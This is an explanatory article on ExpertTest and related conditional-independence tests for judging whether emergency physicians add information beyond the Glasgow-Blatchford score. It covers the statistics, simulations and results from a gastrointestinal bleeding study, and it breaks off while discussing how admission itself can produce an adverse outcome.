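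The loss stays the same if the analyst swaps none of the six pairs, which can happen in one way. It also stays the same if the analyst swaps the pair that reduces the loss and exactly one of the other five, which can happen in five ways. That makes six ties. In the remaining 57 ways, the loss goes up. Since half the ties count on average,

τ = 1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64 = 0.0625

The reported 0.061 differs from this only because 1,000 random datasets give an estimate and not the exact share.

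A much older method, the *sign test*, gives the same number. The physicians admitted the right patient in five of the six pairs. If they had no private information, each pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability of getting at least five right by luck. The probability of getting all six right is 1/64 and that of getting exactly five right is 6/64, so the usual p-value is 7/64, or 0.109. Some statisticians count only half the probability of the observed result, which gives a *mid-p-value* of 4/64.

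The two match because tossing a coin to decide whether to swap a pair makes it equally likely to end up right or wrong, whichever it was in the real records. The number of right pairs in a swapped dataset therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in six tosses. For yes-or-no decisions, ExpertTest amounts to pairing similar patients and running a sign test with the ties counted half. Chen and colleagues call a general form of this betting on pairs. The analyst bets on which decision belongs with which outcome, and scores +1 for a pair that goes as predicted, −1 for one that goes the other way, and 0 if the two decisions or the two outcomes are the same.

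Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, study a test that uses the same arithmetic and that medical researchers often use for before-and-after comparisons. It also counts only the pairs whose two results differ, and treats each of them as a coin toss. They recommend the mid-p version because the usual p-value is too conservative with small numbers.

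A test based on the mid-p-value can be too strict or too lenient, as Habiger and Rudra (2026) explain in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*. Suppose the analyst rejects whenever the mid-p-value is 0.05 or less. With six loss-changing pairs, all six must favor the physicians, which would happen by luck alone 1.6% of the time. With four pairs, all four must favor them, which would happen by luck 6.25% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%. This excess seems to be rare in practice. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the error rate of a two-sided version in 9,595 scenarios, and it never exceeded 5%.

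A τ of 0.0625 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but six pairs are very little evidence. If twelve loss-changing pairs had split in the same proportion, ten to two, the mid-p-value would have been 0.011.

### Using a score as the only feature

The analyst can also test whether physicians improve on the Glasgow-Blatchford score itself, by using the total score as X, pairing patients with the same total and swapping their decisions as before. Alur and colleagues also ran this version on the bleeding data. They regard it as the weaker one because a rejection would show only that physicians add information to that particular score, and physicians might be getting that information from the score's own nine inputs.

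For example, suppose that half the patients who score 4 have fainted and have liver disease, and that 30% of them have an adverse outcome. The other half score 4 because of melena and two blood results, and their risk is 10%. A physician admits the patients who fainted and sends the others home, using only information on the form.

If the analyst matches on the total, many pairs will contain one patient from each group. A swap increases the loss in the 27% of these mixed pairs where only the patient who fainted has an adverse outcome, and reduces it in the 7% where only the other patient does. Swaps are therefore nearly four times as likely to increase the loss as to reduce it, and with a large enough sample the analyst would reject the null hypothesis. If the analyst matches on all nine inputs instead, both patients in every pair get the same decision, so swaps don't change the loss and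 τ is about one half. A better formula could replace this physician, as it could the one who went by the pulse.

The narrower version is still useful, partly because patients with the same score are much easier to find than patients with the same features. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) consider a physician who must decide which of two patients has a collapsed lung. If the patients' chest X-rays were identical and the physician could still tell, they must have used information from outside the image. An analyst is unlikely to find two identical X-rays, but an algorithm that turns each image into a probability will give many patients nearly the same number.

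Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, compared radiologists with an algorithm of that kind, using a different method from ExpertTest. They found that five radiologists' readings added considerable predictive information to one model's probabilities. The radiologists and the model had worked from the same chest X-rays, so a better model might extract that information from the images.

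## How often does the test err, and what other tests are there?

ExpertTest can err by making a false rejection or by missing information that physicians have. Its *power* is the probability that it detects such information. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of a false rejection and study power by simulation.

### A limit on false rejections

Suppose that physicians add nothing and that the analyst rejects when τ is no more than α, usually 0.05. The probability of a false rejection is then at most

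α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs and K the number of swapped datasets. The last term allows for the fact that the analyst tries only some of the possible swaps. With 1,000 swapped datasets it adds 0.001. The middle term allows for imperfect matches, and ε (epsilon) is the worst mismatch within any pair.

To see what ε measures, suppose Anna and Beth differ slightly on the record. Physicians admit 62% of patients like Anna and 60% of patients like Beth. If the physician admitted exactly one of the two, the probability that it was Anna is

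(0.62 × 0.40) / (0.62 × 0.40 + 0.38 × 0.60) = 0.521

The analyst's fair coin has a probability of 0.5, which is off by 0.021 for this pair. ε is the largest such gap among the L pairs. The gap is zero if the two patients match exactly, whatever the physicians' habits. It is also zero if both patients got the same decision, since a swap then changes nothing.

Even a small ε can allow a high rate of false rejections when there are many pairs. If ε is 0.021, the upper limit on that rate is 24% with ten pairs and 93% with 100. The true rate may be far lower, because the formula treats every pair as if it were as badly matched as the worst one.

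The formula also ignores the outcomes, although a mismatch misleads the test only if it affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose Anna looks clearly sicker on the record than Beth. Physicians admit 70% of patients like Anna and 50% of patients like Beth. Adverse outcomes occur in 30% of patients like Anna and 10% of patients like Beth. Physicians who used only the record would then appear to be right in 62% of the loss-changing pairs of this kind, because the sicker patient is more likely both to be admitted and to have an adverse outcome. If Anna and Beth had the same risk, these physicians would be right in exactly half of such pairs, however much the admission rates differed.

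Chen and colleagues prove a limit that takes this into account, for a test that goes through all possible swaps. For each pair, the analyst multiplies the difference in the probability of admission by the difference in risk. The false-rejection rate exceeds α by at most four times the sum of these products. If each of 100 pairs differs by two percentage points on both measures, the excess is at most 4 × 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. With α at 5%, the limit is 21%, compared with 93% under the earlier formula.

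### When no two patients match exactly

Two patients will almost never have the same hemoglobin if the laboratory reports enough decimal places. For continuous features, Alur and colleagues assume that physicians treat nearly identical records nearly alike. They write Q(ŷ | x) for the probability of decision ŷ given features x, and require that for any two patients

Q(ŷ | x) / Q(ŷ | x′) ≤ 1 + c × (distance between x and x′)

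for some constant c. This is a *smoothness* condition. Physicians who admitted everyone with a systolic blood pressure below 100 and nobody else would violate it, since they would treat readings of 99 and 101 in opposite ways. The condition places no restriction on how the outcome depends on the features.

Under this condition, the false-rejection rate approaches α as the number of patients, n, grows, if L grows more slowly than n^(1/d), where d is the number of features. The distance between paired patients shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/d), and the mismatches add up over all L pairs.

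For the 3,617 patients in the bleeding study, n^(1/d) is 3,617 with one feature, 60 with two, and about 2.5 with nine. Raising it to ten with nine features would take a billion patients. The theorem does not directly give a maximum number of pairs, because that depends on c, which nobody knows for real physicians. But a test on two or three pairs would be useless, because even if three pairs all favored the physicians, τ would be about 0.06, which is too high to reject at the usual threshold.

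In practice, therefore, the guarantee depends on exact matches. Alur and colleagues obtained them by using the Glasgow-Blatchford score's bands instead of the raw measurements, so that hemoglobin levels of 10.4 and 11.4 count as equal. The bands allow 4,480 combinations of the nine inputs, more than there were patients, but some combinations are evidently common, because the researchers found 1,000 pairs that matched on all nine. For those pairs ε is zero, and the chance of a false rejection is at most 5.1%. This guarantee covers algorithms that receive the bands, but not those that receive more detailed information, such as the exact hemoglobin level.

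### What the simulations found

Alur and colleagues first tried the test on the inaccurate forecaster who sees only the signs of X and U. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases each and used 100 pairs from each. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of the datasets. They then treated U as a recorded feature and matched on both X and U, so the forecaster no longer had any private information. The test now rejected in 3% of the datasets, which is consistent with the intended 5% rate of false rejections.

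A second set of simulations measured power. In each simulated pair the two cases had identical features, and exactly one of them had the outcome. The simulated expert picked the right one with a fixed probability. Alur and colleagues used one pair for every eight cases:

- With 1,200 cases, and therefore 150 pairs, the test reached 80% power when the expert was right about 60% of the time.
- With 200 cases and 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time.
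- For 600 cases and 75 pairs, the arithmetic of the sign test puts the figure at about 64%.

With the sample fixed at 600 cases and the expert's success rate at 70%, the test's power was around 50% with 20 pairs and 80% with 40. Adding more pairs soon made little difference.

These sample sizes are a poor guide to how many patients a hospital would need, because every pair in the simulations was loss-changing, whereas only six of 100 were in the earlier run on the bleeding data. At that rate, a hospital would need about 2,500 matched pairs, or 5,000 patients, to get the 150 loss-changing pairs of the largest simulation.

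In the last simulation, Alur and colleagues gave 500 cases three features each, with values between 0 and 10. The outcome was the sum of the three features plus noise, and the expert's forecast was the same sum plus separate noise, so the expert added no information beyond the features. The false-rejection rate rose sharply as the researchers used more pairs, and when they paired all 500 cases, the test rejected every time.

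Greedy matching leaves the cases without close matches until the end. In those late pairs, one case has a much larger sum than the other, so it usually has both the higher forecast and the higher outcome. The test then detects a real relationship between forecast and outcome, but the features fully explain it. The simulation is a hard case for the test because the features strongly influence both forecast and outcome. An emergency physician's decisions may follow the record less closely. Alur and colleagues advise analysts to use their knowledge of the field to judge whether paired cases are similar enough.

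A larger sample can make false rejections more likely in tests that shuffle within bins of similar cases. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper also titled *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, point out that this can happen if the bins stay the same, because many small mismatches add up to a detectable pattern. The analyst then needs narrower bins, but bins that are too narrow contain too few cases for the test to detect anything.

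### Why a failure to reject proves little

A large τ can mean that physicians know nothing extra, or that the test was unlikely to detect what they know. With six loss-changing pairs, the test rejects only if the physicians were right in all six. Physicians who pick the right patient in 80% of such pairs would get all six right 26% of the time, so the test would miss their expertise about three times in four.

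Three correct pairs out of six is consistent with guessing, but the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' true success rate in such pairs runs from 12% to 88%. A large τ is therefore not enough to show that a hospital's physicians add nothing. The hospital would also have to show that this interval is narrow and close to 50%.

More data would not solve the problem if physicians use what they know badly, because the test is designed to detect decisions with fewer errors. Suppose physicians rightly admit patients on blood thinners but wrongly send home quiet patients who are sicker than they seem. The physicians will mostly be right in pairs where the drug explains their different decisions, and mostly wrong where the patient's manner does. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, they cancel out and τ tends to fall around one half, even though the physicians have noticed two things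 that help predict the outcome and that no algorithm can get from the record.

An analyst could use a two-sided test, which also rejects when swaps reduce the errors unusually often. This would detect physicians whose private information mostly makes their decisions worse, but not those whose good and bad uses of it cancel out.

### No test works for every continuous distribution

Continuous features are also a problem for other tests of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this is unavoidable. If a test keeps its false-rejection rate at 5% or less for every continuous distribution in which physicians add nothing, then it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting when physicians do add something, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at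 random one time in 20.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with an example in which two quantities are created by adding separate noise to the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number. The two quantities will look strongly related to each other and unrelated to the number. The number accounts for their whole relationship, but an analyst would have to know to look at the thirtieth digit to see this.

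Shah and Peters's proof applies the same trick to any test. It compares a hospital whose physicians have private information with a hypothetical second hospital, where the far decimal digits of each patient's hemoglobin encode the physician's decision. The two hospitals' records differ too little to affect the test, so if it often rejects for the first hospital, it also often rejects for the second. But at the second hospital, anyone who knew the code could work out the decision from the features, so the decision adds no information and every rejection is false.

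The theorem applies even if the decision and the outcome are each yes or no, as long as the features are continuous. If the features take only a few values, the analyst can test within each group of patients with identical features and combine the results. Kim and colleagues show that a test's power depends on whether the same feature values recur. If the features are discrete but have vastly more possible combinations than there are patients, a test that is valid for all such data also has almost no power.

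The theorem means that with continuous features, a rejection is only as convincing as the assumption it relies on about how decisions or outcomes vary with those features. For example, it is reasonable to assume that physicians do not respond to the thirtieth digit of a blood test. Several assumptions are possible, and some are easier to defend for a hospital than others.

### What the other tests assume

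One option is to assume that the analyst knows how likely physicians are to admit a patient with given features. *Panning for Gold* (2016), by Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, introduced a test that relies on this assumption, the conditional randomization test. The analyst builds a model that gives each patient's probability of admission from the features alone, then uses it to generate many sets of fake decisions for all the patients. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all the fake sets do, the physicians must have used information that the features do not contain.

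This test uses every patient, including those who resemble nobody else. It can also use records without outcomes. For example, a hospital may have ten years of admission decisions but have followed up only a few thousand patients. It can still use all ten years to model how its physicians decide. The same paper develops a new version of *knockoffs*, a method that Rina Foygel Barber and Candès proposed in 2015. This version applies the idea to many variables at once. The analyst generates one fake copy of each variable and keeps the variables that predict the outcome clearly better than their copies. Knockoffs inspired Alur and colleagues to develop ExpertTest.

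If the model of the physicians is wrong, the fake decisions are not a fair comparison. The conditional permutation test, which reshuffles the real decisions, is less sensitive to such errors. Berrett and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, errors in the model increase false rejections no more in their test than in the conditional randomization test.

Shah and Peters assume instead that the analyst can predict both the decision and the outcome reasonably well from the features. Their *generalised covariance measure* uses two regressions to estimate each patient's probability of admission and risk of an adverse outcome. The analyst subtracts these estimates from the actual decision and outcome, then multiplies the two remainders for each patient. If physicians add no information, the products average about zero.

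The earlier example of 100 matching patients shows the calculation. Physicians admitted 60 of them, and nine of the ten adverse outcomes occurred among those 60. For every patient, the predicted probability of admission is 0.6 and the predicted risk of an adverse outcome is 0.1. A patient who was admitted and had an adverse outcome contributes (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1), or 0.36. One who was admitted and did well contributes 0.4 × (−0.1), or −0.04. The average over all 100 patients is 0.03, which is 2.4 standard errors above zero and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Counting the possible splits exactly gives 0.04. The p-values differ because the first relies on a large-sample approximation, which is inaccurate with only ten adverse outcomes.

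For the measure to be reliable, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. A good model of the physicians can therefore make up for a mediocre model of the outcome, or the reverse, much as in Chen and colleagues' limit for matched pairs. Shah and Peters argue that this assumption is easier to judge, because statisticians have plenty of experience choosing regression methods. But like ExpertTest, the measure can miss information that the physicians' decisions carry. If physicians' private information improves their decisions about younger patients and worsens their decisions about older ones, the products can average zero.

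*Kernel* tests, which use a formula called a kernel to measure how similar two cases are, can detect such patterns. They also compare the parts of the decision and the outcome that regression leaves unexplained, but they test for relationships among patients with similar features, so opposite effects in young and old patients need not cancel. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of this approach, as He and colleagues show.

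The extra sensitivity can also cause false rejections. Any error in the regressions leaves a trace of the features in both remainders, and a kernel test may reject because of that trace even when the expert has no private information. In two of He and colleagues' simulated scenarios, tests with an intended false-rejection rate of 5% rejected falsely 21% and 10% of the time. In another, false rejections were too common for some kernel settings when the regressions were fitted on 200 cases, but stayed under control with 1,000. If the regression errors stay the same while the test sample grows, the test will eventually reject almost every time. He and colleagues warn that fitting the regressions on one half of the data and testing on the other does not solve this.

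Two papers from 2026 report progress, though the theorem still applies to both. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* presents a kernel test whose excess false rejections stay limited over a finite period if its estimates are accurate enough. On several difficult benchmarks, the test tended to control false rejections substantially better than earlier methods, with competitive power. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* describes a way to correct an existing test's error rate. In a simulation with 200 cases and ten features, the correction brought false rejections much closer to the intended rate but reduced power.

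For a score with nine coarse inputs, ExpertTest is a reasonable choice because exact matches are available and it requires no model. Chen and colleagues prove that restricting a test to pairs loses only a limited amount of power compared with the best possible test, if decisions and outcomes vary smoothly with the features. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale well to large numbers of features, and expect a kernel test to have more power there. A hospital testing its physicians against an algorithm that uses the full medical record would probably need one of the model-based methods.

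*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the swapping test to college advisers, with administrative data as the features and the adviser's action in place of a prediction. Advisers act to change what happens to a student, so an action can be related to the outcome simply because it worked. The study therefore treats a rejection as necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their help expertly.

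### Adding the physician's judgment to a model

The most familiar approach is to put the physician's judgment into a regression along with the features and see whether it earns any weight. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual model is

log odds of an adverse outcome = a + b₁X₁ + … + b₉X₉ + gŶ

If physicians add nothing and the rest of the model is correct, g is zero. The analyst estimates g and tests whether it differs from zero. This method uses all the patients, needs no matching, and estimates how strongly the decision is associated with the outcome after accounting for the features.

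Economists use a similar test to compare forecasts. In *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, Ray Fair and Robert Shiller (1990) regressed actual economic growth on the growth that two models had forecast. If both forecasts get nonzero weight, each contains information that the other lacks. If only one does, it *encompasses* the other, which can be discarded. As with ExpertTest, it doesn't matter which forecast is more accurate. In the example with X and U, regressing the outcome on X and the expert's report gives a weight of 0.22 to the report of the expert who uses U and zero to that of the expert who does not, although their mean squared errors are the same.

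Psychologists reached a similar idea through the *lens model*, which describes how people judge something they cannot see from cues that they can. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker wrote its central equation in the form that researchers still use:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between judgment and outcome. Rₑ and Rₛ measure how well linear models of the recorded cues predict the outcome and the judgment, respectively, and G is the correlation between those two models' predictions. The first term is therefore the accuracy that comes from using the recorded cues linearly. C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. For the expert who uses U, C is 0.29 and the second term contributes 0.18 to an r of 0.53. For the expert who ignores U, C is zero and r is 0.43.

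C captures both private information and more complicated uses of the recorded cues, because linear models leave out both. The regression test has the same problem. Berrett and colleagues note that such tests fail to control false rejections when the model is wrong.

For example, suppose a quarter of patients have both a low hemoglobin and a fast pulse, a quarter have only the low hemoglobin, a quarter have only the fast pulse, and a quarter have neither. The risk is 40% for patients with both signs and 10% for everyone else. A physician admits exactly those with both. A model that adds a fixed amount of risk for each sign predicts a risk of 2.5% for patients with neither sign, 17.5% for those with one, and 32.5% for those with both. Once the analyst adds the physician's decision, the model fits perfectly by giving the decision a weight of 30 percentage points and the two signs no weight.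 The physician then seems to have a great deal of private information, but used only the two signs. ExpertTest avoids this mistake by matching patients on both signs.

Analysts can guard against this by using a more flexible model. Alur and colleagues suggest training one algorithm on the features and another on the features plus the expert's decision, then comparing the two on new cases. They consider this a useful complement to ExpertTest, but most learning algorithms do not produce a p-value as simple to interpret as ExpertTest's. In later work on combining experts with algorithms, Alur and colleagues run a separate regression on the expert's prediction within each group of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart.

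Medical researchers often report the AUC of a model with and without a new predictor and test whether the difference is significant. Margaret Pepe and colleagues (2013), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, explain why this is a poor test for added information. They prove that a predictor adds nothing to the existing ones exactly when even the best use of it leaves the AUC unchanged. The two null hypotheses are therefore equivalent, so a test of the predictor's regression coefficient already tests both. The usual test for a difference between AUCs was not designed for comparing a model with an extension of it, and is much too conservative there. The difference in AUC can therefore appear insignificant even when the predictor's coefficient is clearly nonzero. The AUCs are still worth reporting because they describe how much the ranking of patients improves.

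### Physicians' estimates in clinical models

The best-known early study of this kind is SUPPORT, which followed seriously ill patients in five US teaching hospitals. In *The SUPPORT prognostic model*, William Knaus and colleagues (1995) predicted whether patients would survive for 180 days, using diagnosis, age, laboratory values and other recorded facts. On new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.78 and was about as accurate as the physicians. Combining the model with the physicians' estimates raised the AUC to 0.82.

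Michael Detsky and colleagues (2017) asked physicians and nurses to predict the outcomes of 303 patients in intensive care. Adding these predictions to a model of objective clinical variables significantly improved its predictions of death in hospital, death within six months, and whether patients would return to their original home. However, a physician's pessimism can contribute to a death in intensive care, because it may influence the decision to withdraw treatment.

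In a larger study, Danny Wong and colleagues (2020) collected data on 22,631 operations in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Within 30 days, 1.4% of patients had died in hospital. A risk calculator called SORT had an AUC of 0.90 and the clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regression model that combined the two reached 0.92.

In all three studies, clinicians added information to a model that was about as accurate as they were, or that used a good selection of objective data. The studies are weaker evidence that clinicians had private information in the strict sense, because they could read the whole chart and the models received only selected items from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from facts that a better model could have used, as with the radiologists who added information to a model that used the same X-rays.

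Most of these clinicians also gave graded estimates of risk, unlike the physicians in the bleeding study. A hospital that asked its emergency physicians to write down a percentage risk for each patient would have more data to test, including data on patients whom all the physicians would admit.

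## What did the test find in patients with gastrointestinal bleeding?

In the bleeding study, Alur and colleagues had only the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients, not percentage estimates. The 3,617 patients came to three hospitals in one large academic health system between January 2014 and December 2018.

### The patients and the outcome

The researchers searched the hospitals' database for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding and confirmed the cases by reading the charts. A patient qualified if the chart mentioned vomited blood, melena or red blood in the stool, whether the patient had reported it or an examination had found it. They excluded people who were bleeding from somewhere else, such as the nose, and anyone whose record lacked one of the score's nine inputs. If physicians sent some patients home without ordering blood tests, this step would have excluded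 them too. Of the 3,627 patients who remained, ten had no clear record of admission or discharge.

The sample includes both upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score only for upper bleeding, but Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study that validated it for lower bleeding too.

A patient had an adverse outcome if at least one of these things happened:

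- The patient needed an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, whether through an endoscope, by interventional radiology or in surgery. An endoscopy or colonoscopy that only looked for the source did not count.
- The patient died within 30 days of the emergency visit.
- The patient went home at first but entered the hospital with bleeding within 30 days.

Transfusions are not on the list, although the Glasgow-Blatchford score is meant to predict them. A patient who was admitted, received blood and left without a procedure therefore usually counts as not having needed admission.

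Alur and colleagues treat an admission as a forecast that one of these events will happen, because hospitals want emergency physicians to anticipate them. Clinical guidelines discourage admitting patients who do not need urgent treatment, and a Medicare program gives US hospitals an incentive not to discharge patients who will return within 30 days. But physicians can admit patients for other reasons. A physician might admit a frail man because he lives alone, without expecting any of the three events, and the study would still count the admission as a wrong forecast if none occurred.

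### How accurate the physicians and the score were

Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a given score. The last column gives rough numbers, calculated from the rounded percentages, for the 1,500 or so patients who had an adverse outcome.

| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Adverse outcomes among those sent home |
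|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% | 15 |
| Admit above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% | 30 |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% | 45 |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% | 410 |

Admitting only patients who score above 1, the cut-off in the American guideline, is more accurate than the physicians' decisions and almost as sensitive. It would have sent home about 190 more patients who turned out to be fine and about 15 more who did not. A hospital that considers a missed bleed more than about 13 times as bad as a needless admission would still prefer the physicians' decisions.

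The most accurate cut-off is 7, but it misses more than a quarter of the adverse outcomes. Alur and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99% in a rule for sending patients home. In these data even a cut-off of 1 falls slightly short of that, though the guidelines' standard applies to a somewhat different outcome. Sending all 3,617 patients home would have been 58% accurate, which is better than the physicians' decisions, but it would clearly have been unacceptable.

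Alur and colleagues describe the score as arguably better than the physicians, but the two look close to equal when we also consider sensitivity. A cut-off of 0 gives the same sensitivity as the physicians but leads to slightly more admissions, while a cut-off of 1 leads to fewer admissions but more missed adverse outcomes. From this table alone, a hospital might conclude that its physicians were doing roughly what the score does, but more slowly and at greater expense.

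### What happened when the researchers swapped decisions

Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest with five different numbers of pairs, using 1,000 swapped datasets for each. In a pair where a swap changed the loss, the physicians counted as right if they had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome and discharged the one who did not.

| Pairs (L) | Loss-changing pairs, physicians right | Loss-changing pairs, physicians wrong | p-value (τ) | Pairs that do not match exactly |
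|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | None |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | None |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 | None |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 | None |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 | 265 |

The 100-pair run from the hand calculation narrowly misses the usual significance threshold. Its result also depends on an arbitrary choice of pairs, because many more than 100 matched exactly and the procedure had no basis for choosing among them. With 250 or more pairs, the test clearly rejects the null hypothesis.

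The result for 1,000 pairs is the safest to rely on. Every pair matches on all nine inputs, so the 5.1% limit on false rejections applies, and 44 of the pairs are loss-changing. The same limit applies to the rows for 250 and 500 pairs, but they contain less evidence. They do not independently confirm the result, since all five rows draw on the same patients.

The last row pairs every patient except one. This required 265 pairs of patients who differed on at least one input, so the limit on false rejections no longer holds. The procedure takes exact matches first, so it must have found 1,543 of them before it ran out. Stopping there would have kept the limit and used more of the data than the earlier rows did. The mismatches matter little to the conclusion, because the test had already rejected the null hypothesis without them.

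The p-values in the last three rows look alike because 1,000 swapped datasets cannot produce a value smaller than 1/1,001. The sign test can produce smaller values. Under the hypothesis that physicians had no private information, the split of 42 to two has a mid-p-value of about three in 100 billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation for it.

### How much evidence this is

The tiny p-value comes from a small part of the data. Only 44 of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs could change the loss, and only 70 of all 1,808 pairs could. With random pairing, about 12% of pairs could have changed the loss. Matching reduced that to about 4%, because patients with the same features tend to get the same decision and have the same outcome.

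Every loss-changing pair contains exactly one patient whom the physician sent home. The finding therefore depends on which patients physicians discharged, and these were only about 14% of the total, or roughly 500 people. In the 1,000-pair test, all the evidence comes from 44 of them and the 44 admitted patients they were matched with. In 42 of these 44 pairs, the discharged patient did well and the admitted one did not.

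Pairs in which physicians admitted both patients do not count against them, even if only one patient had an adverse outcome, so the result does not mean that physicians can tell similar-looking patients apart 95% of the time. The study shows very little about whether physicians know which of their admitted patients will need a procedure, since they made the same decision about all of them. The test also pools all the physicians' decisions, so it cannot show that each physician adds information. A few perceptive ones might account for much of the result.

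In these matched pairs, the ratio of 42 to two gives a rough estimate of how much higher the odds of an adverse outcome are for admitted patients than for discharged patients with the same features. If the risk for discharged patients with certain features were 2%, odds 21 times as high would put the risk for matching admitted patients at 30%. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for that 30% runs from about 10% to nearly 80%. Some of the gap may also come from how the study defined outcomes, because only patients in hospital can have a procedure there.

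### Two checks with different features

Alur and colleagues repeated the test with two other definitions of X. In one, patients matched if they had the same total score. In the other, X included the five yes-or-no inputs (counting sex as one) and the actual measurements of blood urea nitrogen, hemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse, rather than the score's bands for those measurements.

| Pairs (L) | Total score: right, wrong | p-value | Actual measurements: right, wrong | p-value |
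|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4, 0 | 0.043 | 5, 0 | 0.015 |
| 250 | 11, 2 | 0.004 | 13, 2 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 21, 3 | below 0.001 | 23, 3 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 36, 3 | below 0.001 | 36, 6 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 71, 5 | below 0.001 | 66, 6 | below 0.001 |

All but five of the 1,808 pairs match exactly on the total score, including all of the first 1,000. The result shows that physicians improve on the Glasgow-Blatchford score itself. They do not do so only by weighing its nine inputs better, because their advantage remained when patients were matched on all nine. The split was then 42 to two, about as lopsided as the 36 to three found when matching on the total score.

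Two patients in the same band can have different hemoglobin levels, and a physician can see the difference on the laboratory report. Some of what looks like private information in the main test could be just this difference. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the actual measurements, the physicians were still right in 36 of 42 loss-changing pairs, or 86%, compared with 95% in the main test. The drop may mean that the exact values explain a little of the result, or it may be chance.

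No two patients matched exactly in this version, so the guarantee against false rejections no longer holds. Alur and colleagues instead rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and looked at the distances between paired patients. The largest possible distance is 3, and two patients who differ only in whether they have liver disease are 1 apart. With up to 1,000 pairs, all the distances were very close to zero. With 1,808 pairs, some exceeded 0.9, and the researchers concluded that the false-rejection rate for that number of pairs was probably well above 5%.

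Two patients whose distance is near zero can still differ in a way that matters to a physician. If hemoglobin ranged from 3 to 18 in these patients, a difference of a full gram would count as only 0.07. But the mismatches would have to be severe to produce this result by themselves. In pairs like the earlier example, where Anna looks clearly sicker than Beth, physicians who used only the record would appear to be right 62% of the time. Even if every pair were that badly matched, they would get at least 36 of 42 right less than once in 1,000 tries, so the physicians very probably used something beyond the exact measurements too.

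### Which algorithms the result covers

Taken at face value, the main test shows that these physicians' decisions contained some information about adverse outcomes that no algorithm could extract from the nine inputs when they are grouped into the score's bands. The check with actual measurements extends this conclusion to algorithms given the precise laboratory values, though with less certainty.

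The result does not extend to every algorithm that could read the patient's record. The 2024 paper by Alur and colleagues is unclear on this point when it introduces the same patients. It describes the question as whether physicians can distinguish patients with identical electronic health records, but then groups patients who match only on the nine inputs. Two women with the same nine values may have very different records. One may have had a hemoglobin of 11.4 for years, while the other's was 14 last month. A physician who looked up these old results would add information to the score, but an algorithm with access to them could use them just as well.

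Three researchers from the bleeding study helped to build such an algorithm. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model* (2024), Shung, Chan and colleagues trained a model on 2,546 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the structured data fields available in the record within four hours of arrival. They tested it on 850 other patients from the same two hospitals and 926 from a third. With sensitivity set at 99%, the model correctly identified 37.9% of patients as very low risk, compared with 18.5% for the Glasgow-Blatchford score and 11.7% for the Oakland score.

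The health record therefore contains a good deal of useful information that the score leaves out, and the physicians in the bleeding study could read the record. They may have used it, what they saw and heard at the bedside, or both. ExpertTest with nine inputs cannot separate these sources. The model's 37.9% is also not directly comparable with the physicians' specificity of 24%, because Shung and colleagues counted transfusions as bad outcomes and did not count readmissions.

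In their plain-language summary, Alur and colleagues conclude that accurate triage still requires input from expert physicians. The data support this when the alternative is an algorithm that uses only the nine inputs. To support the conclusion for a model like the one Shung and colleagues built, someone would have to repeat the test with that model's inputs, or at least its predictions, as X.

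## Could something other than expertise explain the result?

Luck cannot plausibly explain a split of 42 pairs to two. But ExpertTest detects any link between decisions and outcomes among patients with matching features, and such a link can arise even if physicians know nothing about their patients beyond those features. For example, admission itself may lead to the recorded outcome.

### How admission can create an adverse outcome

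Alur and colleagues assume that decisions do not affect outcomes, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. This may not hold for admissions, because the study's adverse outcomes include urgent procedures to stop bleeding, which take place in hospital. If a physician admits a woman with a bleeding ulcer and a specialist treats it, the treatment counts as an adverse outcome, but no adverse outcome would be recorded if she went home and the same ulcer healed unaided.

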